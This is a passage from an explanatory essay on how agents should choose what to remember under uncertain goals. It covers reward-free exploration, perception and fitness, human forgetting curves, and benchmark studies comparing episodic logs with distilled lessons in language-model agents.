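In one simulation, an agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, although always pressing the same button would have reached it in 50%. An agent that also received its last few observations and actions reached it in 88%. Once the agents with memory had tried one direction and returned to the fork, the researchers could tell from an agent's internal state which world it was in at least 97% of the time. But memory doesn't explain all the differences in success. One agent that had a memory and was also told which world it was in succeeded only 78% of the time, so some of the failures must come from the training.

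### The price of preparing for any goal

An agent that must be ready for every goal also has to explore more. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and colleagues (2020) study an agent that explores before it learns what earns rewards, and must then choose well without exploring further. They prove that in an environment with S states and A actions, the number of trial runs the agent needs in the worst case grows in proportion to S²A, and they give a method that comes close to this minimum.

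When an agent knows its reward in advance, the number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to SA, because it can estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, which is one number for each state and action. An agent that doesn't know its reward may need the probability of each possible next state, which is S numbers for each state and action. In a depot with 100 states, preparing for any reward could therefore take about 100 times as many runs, ignoring constants and the effect of longer runs.

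The agent has to explore this broadly only once, because the same exploration serves any number of rewards. Exploring afresh for each new goal would add up to the same amount of exploration after about 100 goals, so an agent that expects only three or four would do better to explore separately for each.

People may also find it too demanding to learn how their environment works. One practical reason to learn how a video game works, rather than just how to win it, is that you could then pursue other goals, such as losing as badly as possible. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* reports two experiments that varied how much this kind of causal knowledge was worth to the participants. The participants did not build causal representations of the changing environments they had to control. This result counts against assuming that creatures with changing goals will automatically learn how their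 world works, though it doesn't show that the knowledge would have been useless to the participants.

### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution favours useful perception over accurate perception. Mark and colleagues (2010) compare perception to the icons on a computer's desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works. Perception that hides the truth also saves time and energy.

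Suppose an animal chooses between two pools, each equally likely to have very low, low, high or very high salt. Low or high salt is worth 10 to the animal, and either extreme is worth 0. The animal sees each pool only as blue or green. If blue means one of the two lower levels and green the two higher, the colours follow the order of the levels but don't help the animal choose, so it gets 5 on average. If blue means one of the two middle levels and green the extremes, it can choose a blue pool whenever there is one, and gets 7.5 on average.

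Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, prove more generally that a strategy of maximizing expected fitness does consistently better than one that tries to estimate the true state of the world.

This is partly because they define the truth strategy as picking the most probable state of the world and acting as if it were certain. The walker with a credence of 0.8 that her mushroom is edible would therefore eat it, for an expected utility of −12. Her mistake comes from ignoring the 20% chance that the mushroom isn't edible, not from caring about the truth. An agent that had accurate credences and maximized expected utility would leave the mushroom alone, as would an agent following the fitness strategy.

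The philosopher Jonathan Cohen has made other criticisms, which Hoffman summarizes in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). One is that Hoffman and his colleagues are really arguing for accurate perception of fitness. In the example, "blue" would then tell the animal something true, namely that the water is good to drink. Hoffman says he and his colleagues answered these criticisms in 2015. But even if Cohen is right, a sense that detects only what is good to drink misses most of what is true about the pool.

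Marlene Berke and colleagues posed a more direct challenge in 2022 with simulations of evolution. They point out that a person may see a stick as firewood on one occasion and as a weapon on another, but the stick looks the same both times, so a single perceptual system has to serve many goals. In the simulations, the most successful perceptual systems became more accurate as the number of independent goals increased, until there was little difference between a useful system and a truthful one.

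To see why, suppose the animal sometimes wants to drink and sometimes needs as much salt as it can get. To drink, it has to distinguish the middle levels from the extremes, and to find salt it has to distinguish the higher levels from the lower ones. Together those distinctions separate all four levels, so an animal that has to do both well needs more than two colours.

This is a good reply to the claim that useful perception generally leaves out the truth, but it doesn't refute Hoffman's more radical idea that even space and time may be unlike anything in reality. An animal could see the four salt levels as four unrelated colours, in any order, and still make the right choices. Wentworth's theorem has the same limit, because under it an agent must store the right distinctions but can encode them in any way.

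### Possible goals and likely goals

The argument from varied goals assumes that an agent must serve every possible goal, but no real agent has to. Suppose a friend tells you that two grains of sand are 3 millimetres apart. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a quiz with a prize for knowing the distance, and the prize is worth 1,000 units to you, remembering the distance is worth only a millionth of a unit.

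A more realistic agent would weight each goal by its probability. Suppose that out of every 100 jobs the parcel robot might get, 97 depend on region, weight or fragility, and 3 depend only on the paper. If it forgets the paper, it can still guess right on half of those 3, so it does an average of 98.5 jobs correctly instead of 100. With each job worth 1 point, remembering the paper is worth 0.015 points per job. The robot should remember it only if the penalty for storing it is smaller than that.

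This is an ordinary pragmatic calculation that depends throughout on the agent's interests. So uncertainty about goals gives an agent a reason to be accurate about many things it has no present use for, but not a reason to ignore usefulness. It also does not solve the problem of trivial truths, since the distance between the grains would still be among the things least worth remembering.

Some goals also give an agent a reason not to know something. Max, who is waiting to watch his show, wants to avoid finding out how it ends. The theorems leave out such cases because they consider only goals about what happens in the world, not goals about what the agent believes.

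The more purposes an agent might have to serve, the broader its knowledge should be. A shopper can leave almost everything off her list because only she will use it, and only that afternoon. Census designers have a much stronger reason to record things they have no use for, because they can't ask the same questions again once the year has passed, and historians may want the answers for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

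What an agent needs to keep also depends on whether it can look again. Richens and colleagues mention the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act on what it currently senses instead of on a stored description. If the parcels were still on an open shelf, the robot could forget their weights and check them when somebody asked. It needs to store the weights only if the parcels will soon be out of reach, or if checking them again would take longer than the job allows.

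## Keeping episodes or keeping lessons

An agent that can't foresee its goals can still guess which memories it will need, because needs tend to recur. Someone who looked up a colleague's extension yesterday is more likely to need it today than an extension she last dialled in March. Human memory seems to follow this pattern closely. The agent also has to decide what form to keep a memory in. It could keep the episode, an account of one experience, or a lesson, a general rule drawn from one or more episodes. Researchers have recently compared these forms in computer programs that keep notes on their own work.

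### Forgetting and the odds of needing something

In work published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. It seems natural to expect forgetting to work like radioactive decay, with the same fraction of what is left disappearing each day. But Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, show that a different curve fits his results well:

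percentage saved = 47.56 × T^−0.126

Here T is the delay in hours. The formula gives savings of about 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Each time the delay doubles, the savings fall by about 8%, so forgetting is quick at first and then very slow.

Anderson and Schooler think memory has this curve because needs recur in the same way. They use the term "need probability" for the chance that a person will need a particular memory now. An efficient system would start with the memories most likely to be needed and stop by the same rule as in Schooler's later model of retrieval.

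Ideally, they would have followed people around and recorded every demand on their memories. They used three substitutes:

- Words in *New York Times* headlines on 730 days in 1986 and 1987. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" has to recall who he is to decide whether to read the article.
- Words that people said to children, who had to recall what each word meant.
- The senders of e-mails that Anderson received between 1985 and 1989.

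They then looked at how well the past 100 days, or the past 100 utterances, predicted the next one. A word that had been in the headlines on 52 of the past 100 days, as "Reagan" had at one point, had about a 52% chance of appearing the next day. For speech to children, the chance was about 0.76 times the past proportion, and for e-mail about 0.9 times.

A word was also less likely to appear the longer it had been absent. The curve that Anderson and Schooler fitted to the headlines puts the chance at about 12% one day after a word last appeared, 2.6% after ten days, and 0.5% after 100 days. The chance falls quickly and then slowly, like Ebbinghaus's savings, and the speech and e-mail data gave curves of the same kind.

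Spacing also has similar effects in memory and in the headlines. People who study something twice in quick succession do better on an immediate test, but worse on a late one, than people who space out their study. Similarly, a word that appeared in headlines twice within a few days was more likely to appear again soon than a word whose appearances were widely spaced. If neither had appeared for a long time, the widely spaced word was more likely to return. A burst of mentions often comes from a brief news story, while mentions weeks apart suggest a subject that keeps coming up.

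The curves have the same shape but differ in steepness. The odds of a word's return fell with an exponent of 0.73, compared with 0.126 for Ebbinghaus's savings. Anderson and Schooler argue that the exponents needn't agree, because recall depends on need probability only indirectly. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to confirm. They accept that someone could call the match a coincidence. The spacing results make coincidence harder to believe, since two unrelated processes would be less likely to share such an odd pattern.

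As in Schooler's later model, the criterion is pragmatic and doesn't depend on truth, so a false rumour that everyone keeps repeating would stay as easy to recall as a fact. But need probability is only half of a pragmatic criterion, because it leaves out how much each use matters. Suppose an office worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing the emergency exit today, and finding it would be worth 100,000 units to her. She has a 20% chance of needing the name of her colleague's dog, which would be worth 5. The dog's name has the higher need probability, but its expected gain is only 1, compared with 10 for the exit. Anderson and Schooler's rule for when to stop searching includes the gain, but we can't tell from headlines whether the gain affects what people remember.

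### Exact words and general meaning

According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, people store a verbatim memory of an experience's exact details and, at the same time, a gist memory of its meaning. Verbatim memories usually fade faster. Someone who hears that a bus leaves at 7:42 may remember by evening only that it leaves before eight.

In a 1995 experiment, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words. Each list was made up of words associated with one word that was left out. For example, one list included "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". When people wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word for about 40% of the lists.

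Fuzzy-trace theory attributes this mistake to people remembering the gist. If someone remembers that the words were about sleeping, "sleep" fits that memory at least as well as "bed" does. Another explanation is that people think of "sleep" while they listen and later confuse having thought of it with having heard it. Either way, they recall something that fits the general pattern but didn't happen.

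The harm this does depends on what the person needs. If a friend asks her what the list was about, she needs only the gist, which is quicker to use than 15 separate words. If it was a shopping list, she may buy flour that wasn't on it because flour goes with eggs and sugar.

### Learning quickly without overwriting the past

The theory of complementary learning systems explains why a brain might need both forms. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a trade-off between learning new things quickly and preserving what one already knows. Suppose a child has learned from many examples that birds fly, and then sees a penguin. If she changed her general idea of birds a great deal after each new example, a single trip to the zoo could undo what she had learned, but if she changed it very little, she would take months to learn about penguins.

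The proposed solution is to have two systems. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* explains that a fast system stores individual examples, and a slow system gradually builds general knowledge, partly from those examples. Researchers usually identify the fast system with the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and the slow one with the neocortex, its outer layer. Recordings from animals support part of this account. Activity patterns that occur in the hippocampus while an animal moves around recur, sped up, while it rests. But the division isn't strict, since the hippocampus may do some abstraction itself.

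Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, use a neural network model to explain why the brain shouldn't replay everything until the slow system has absorbed it all, even if replay builds general knowledge. Moving a memory into general knowledge helps only to the extent that the experience is predictable. If the experience is partly accidental, the slow system starts to learn the accidents too and gets worse at predicting anything new.

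For example, suppose a bus was 2, 9, 0, 4 and 5 minutes late from Monday to Friday, and the delays are random and independent. The average delay of 4 minutes is a more useful lesson than "the bus is 9 minutes late on Tuesdays". If the delays have a variance of σ², predicting next Tuesday's delay from last Tuesday's gives an expected squared error of 2σ², while predicting it from the five-day average gives 1.2σ². But the passenger shouldn't forget Tuesday's delay, because she may have to explain to her boss why she was late. She can remember it as an episode without concluding that the bus is usually that late on Tuesdays.

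Sun and colleagues propose that brains transfer memories out of the hippocampus only when doing so improves generalization. This would explain why some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. Their model shows that such a rule would be sensible, but not that brains follow it.

### Replaying old games

Designers of programs that learn to play video games faced a similar choice. By 2019, some programs stored their experience and trained on random samples of it, a method called experience replay. Others used their experience to learn a model of the game and then trained inside the model.

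SimPLe, which used a learned model, played quite well after 102,400 interactions with each game, or about two hours of play. In its designers' tests, it learned more from this small amount of experience than Rainbow DQN, a program that replayed stored experience. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair to replay. When they let Rainbow DQN train more on each piece of stored experience, it did better overall than SimPLe.

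Their explanation was that a store of past experience already works like a model. Looking up a stored situation and action gives what actually happened next, without error. A learned model used only to generate more experience from the same situations adds errors and little else. A model can be more useful when the agent uses it to plan ahead or to predict what would happen in situations the agent hasn't encountered. MuZero, from the same year, combined stored experience with a learned model by training the model on stored games and then planning with it.

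### Programs that read notes about their own past

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The action might be clicking a link or running code. By default, the agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Designers can give it a memory by adding text to its context, which is everything the model reads before it acts. The text could be full logs of past attempts, or lessons that a language model has written from them.

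*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of memory on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites such as an online shop and a forum. Synapse stores successful attempts whole. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores routines taken from successful attempts. The paper's own system, also called ReasoningBank, stores short pieces of advice from successes and failures, and finds the ones most relevant to each new task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with each language model.

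| Language model | No memory | Whole attempts (Synapse) | Routines (AWM) | Lessons (ReasoningBank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Agents that kept lessons also finished in fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they took 8.3 steps on average, compared with 9.2 for agents that kept whole attempts and 9.7 for agents without memory. On a set of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 57.4% when it kept lessons, 53.4% when it kept whole attempts and 54.0% without memory.

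ReasoningBank had an advantage here because it could learn from failures, which Synapse didn't store. Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of this on the shopping tasks. When both systems used only successes, agents with lessons completed 46.5% of the tasks and agents with whole attempts completed 40.6%. Adding failures raised these figures to 49.7% and 41.7%. Failures therefore explain some of the gap between the systems, but most of it was there without them. A lesson can explain what went wrong in a failed attempt, which a log of the attempt doesn't do.

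The lessons were useful even though the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded. On the shopping tasks, its judgements were right only 72.7% of the time. The success rate hardly changed in simulations with judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate.

Lessons may also be more useful when the new task is less familiar. On another set of web tasks, Ouyang and colleagues measured the percentage of steps that agents got right. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, storing lessons beat storing whole attempts by 0.9 points on new tasks of a familiar kind and by 2.5 points on tasks from new domains. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the leads were 3.7 and 4.2 points. As expected, the lead was larger on new domains for both models, but the differences were small.

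### What rewriting loses

An agent that works for months will collect more lessons than it can easily read. It can keep its notes short by rewriting them after each task, but this can make it less accurate than it would be without notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They observed a program called Dynamic Cheatsheet rewriting its notes while it worked on AppWorld, in which agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. After 60 rounds, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next round, the language model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. Without any notes, it would have been 63.7%.

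Their own system, ACE, never rewrites its notes as a whole. A language model proposes a few new entries at a time, and ordinary software adds them to the list and removes duplicates. Each entry has a count of how often it has helped or done harm. In one test on financial documents, this cut the cost of updating the notes to $2.90, from $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried giving the agent worked examples instead of lessons, as many as would fit in its context. On AppWorld, the average score was 42.4% with neither, 46.0% with worked examples and 59.4% with ACE. On two sets of financial questions, the averages were 69.1%, 69.6% and 81.9%. But ACE depends on good feedback. When it had to learn to label financial documents as it went, without being told the right answers, its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the same model without notes.

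Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, are much less optimistic about lessons. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The language model GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions and had it update a set of lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles using its lessons. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

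A drop like this could be partly luck, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time. A repeat of the experiment with 33 puzzles allowed for this by averaging over ten runs. The model solved 58.5% of the puzzles per attempt without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updating.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then changed what the model could do when it updated its lessons, and measured its accuracy after 400 steps.

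| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting the lessons did the most harm, but seeing the old lessons also did some, probably because the model repeated their mistakes in the new ones. Even lessons that the model wrote without seeing old ones and never rewrote were less useful than the solutions they came from.

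When writing lessons, the model sometimes combined puzzles that needed different rules, and it also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated house, for example, lessons about putting objects somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean them first. When the agent saw many near-copies of one puzzle, its lessons fitted those copies and failed on slight variations, like the passenger's rule about Tuesdays.

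Stronger language models had the same problem. When coding agents had full control of their notes, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without notes.

### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also compared logs of past attempts with lessons from ACE on AppWorld and ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

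| Tasks | Language model | No memory | All past attempts | ACE lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 |
| AppWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 |
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 |

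Past attempts did better in six of the seven rows, with the largest lead in ALFWorld. That game has only six types of task, so an old attempt often shows almost exactly what to do. Web tasks vary more, and their logs are long and full of irrelevant detail, which could explain why lessons did better in the ReasoningBank experiments.

The AppWorld results are harder to reconcile, because ACE's designers found that lessons easily beat worked examples on the same benchmark. They used a different language model, and ACE went over its training tasks up to five times. Access to the right answers also matters. When ACE had them, Qwen3.5-27B reached 76%, compared with 73% using past attempts. Lessons are therefore more useful when their writer has good information about what worked. With weaker feedback, keeping the attempts seems safer.

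In the grid puzzles, Zhang, Lin and colleagues let some language-model agents decide at each step whether to keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a lesson. These agents mostly kept episodes and wrote few lessons, and they generally did better than agents that had to write lessons every time. Removing the episodes reduced accuracy to about what it was without memory, while removing the option to write lessons did no harm.

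### Mistakes that spread

Keeping episodes is not safe either, because an episode can record a bad attempt. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task resembles a stored one, an agent tends to repeat what it did before. If it made a mistake the first time, it is likely to repeat the mistake and then store the new attempt, which gives it two bad examples to copy.

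Xiong and colleagues measured this in a driving agent by comparing it with a version whose stored outputs they had replaced with correct ones. When the agent stored every attempt, or used a loose test to decide what to store, it fell further and further behind that version. With a strict test, it did worse at first because it had fewer examples, but it gradually caught up and was ahead after about 2,000 runs. Deleting records selectively also helped.

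An episode has more influence on an agent when it resembles the current task, which is good only if the episode is worth copying. Need probability therefore has a weakness as a guide to what to keep. A bad example that matches many new tasks will come up often, so this criterion would keep it easy to retrieve. A better rule would also consider how well the agent did when it used the episode.

A lesson drawn from many attempts can still be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built at IBM that merges similar lessons and counts how many went into each. One lesson with a high count was to keep requesting pages of results until one wasn't full. The agent took a full page to be 20 items, but the default was 5, so it stopped after a first page of 5 items and missed the rest. After the researchers corrected the lesson by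 hand, success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The high count showed only that many attempts had suggested the same rule, which is weak evidence that the rule is true.

### How many lessons to keep

Jayaram and colleagues first had a language model reduce its lessons to a short list of highly relevant rules, and it produced 12, which read well. On AppWorld, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory and 82.7% with these rules. It completed 89.3% with a list of 191 lessons from which the researchers had removed only duplicates. Of those lessons, 144 each came from a single episode, so a model summarizing the list would probably have dropped them as unimportant.

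This result resembles what Anderson and Schooler found about headlines, in which most words are rare. Each rare lesson is unlikely to help on a given task, but the chance that at least one of the 144 will help is much higher. If each had an independent 1% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 1 − 0.99^144, or about 76%.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of its lessons than with all of them. It completed 39.9% of the tasks with no lessons, 51.2% with all 199, and 55.4% with about 29 that the system had selected for each task. Jayaram and colleagues warn that gaps of fewer than about five tasks out of 168 could be noise, and the gap between selected lessons and all lessons is about seven tasks. They also chose the best setting by looking at the test results, which makes that setting look somewhat better than it is.

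Longer lists also use more tokens, because the agent rereads them at every step. The full list raised DeepSeek's use from 148,000 to 263,000 tokens per task. For gpt-oss-120b, the selected lessons raised it only from 110,000 to 116,000, while the full list raised it to 166,000. So a large store can add few tokens if the agent can find the right part of it. Jayaram and colleagues had to fix two faults before their agent could do this. The system used information about where lessons came from to choose among them, but the software had been losing track of that information when it merged lessons.

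### Lessons with the record attached

An agent can also keep both lessons and full episodes, and read the episodes only when it needs to. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this with WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the log of the attempt it came from. The agent starts with all the lessons. Its instructions are to open the log if an action fails, or if a lesson is too vague, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

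A lesson from another system shows why this might help. According to the lesson, a household task involving a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp, but the log of the original attempt showed that it was not. An agent that had only the lesson followed it and failed a task that it could do without any memory.

Lee and colleagues used eight sets of tasks, including household games, simulated science experiments and customer service. The average scores were:

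| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| Rules that the agent revises (ExpeL) | 80.3 |
| Routines (AWM) | 81.6 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the logs | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace's lessons with the logs | 90.2 |

They also measured how often each agent failed tasks that it could usually do without memory. Some of these failures happen by chance, and rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%. The rate was 6.5% with WikiTrace's lessons alone and 4.5% with the logs as well.

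Most of the improvement over having no memory therefore came from the lessons, and the logs added 3.2 points. The logs themselves may have contributed less than that, because in the three text games, agents with access to the logs did better than agents without it even in runs where they never opened one. They reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instructions about when to check a lesson may have made them more selective. Lee and colleagues didn't test an agent that had only the logs, so we can't tell from their main results whether the lessons were necessary.

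The agents' behaviour gives better evidence that the logs were useful. In the text games, they opened a log in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones. Their lead over agents with lessons alone was 17.3 points when they were stuck and looked for a specific fact, but only 3.4 points when they were making a routine check. The agents chose when to look, so these runs differed in other ways too. Still, the figures fit the idea that a record should help most when the lesson has left out what the agent needs.

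An agent with both forms can also train on its memories instead of reading them. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) reports that a language model trained with episodes and lessons did better on biology, chemistry and physics questions than one trained with episodes alone. Adding rules that covered many problems gave the best average. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the theory of complementary learning systems, because the general knowledge becomes part of the model while the episodes remain available separately.

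### When a record is worth reading

Reading a whole record takes effort, and a poor reader may miss what it contains. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tested this with questions about logs of agents' past work. One language model given complete logs that were known to contain the answers got 59.6% of the questions right, and another got 65.3%. With relevant extracts and notes instead, they reached 82.5% and 86.3%, but somebody had already picked out the parts that mattered, which an agent can't always count on. A coding agent that could search the complete logs as files did best, with 89.7%.

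WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than its lessons alone. If we treat its average score as a success rate, adding the logs to 100 tasks would produce about 3 more successes and cost as much as 17 more tasks without logs. Each extra success would cost about as much as 5 more tasks. That is worthwhile if a failure means a wrong payment, but not if the agent can simply try again.

An agent should check a lesson against the record when the expected loss from following it blindly is greater than the loss from reading the record. Suppose following a wrong lesson loses 10 units, and reading the record loses 0.5 but always reveals the mistake. If the lesson has a 10% chance of being wrong for the new task, following it blindly has an expected loss of 1, so the agent should read the record. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is 0.3, so the agent should just follow the lesson. A mistake is more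 likely when the new task differs from the old one, or when the lesson came from a failure that nobody fully understood.

An agent that has deleted the record can't make this choice. It can still notice that a lesson isn't working and drop it, but it can't find out whether the lesson was wrong from the start or only unsuited to the new task. If it can easily repeat the original experience, it loses little by deleting the record. A cook who has forgotten why her notes say to bake the bread for 40 minutes can bake another loaf, but a doctor whose notes say only that a patient reacts badly to a drug can't safely give it again to find out what happened.
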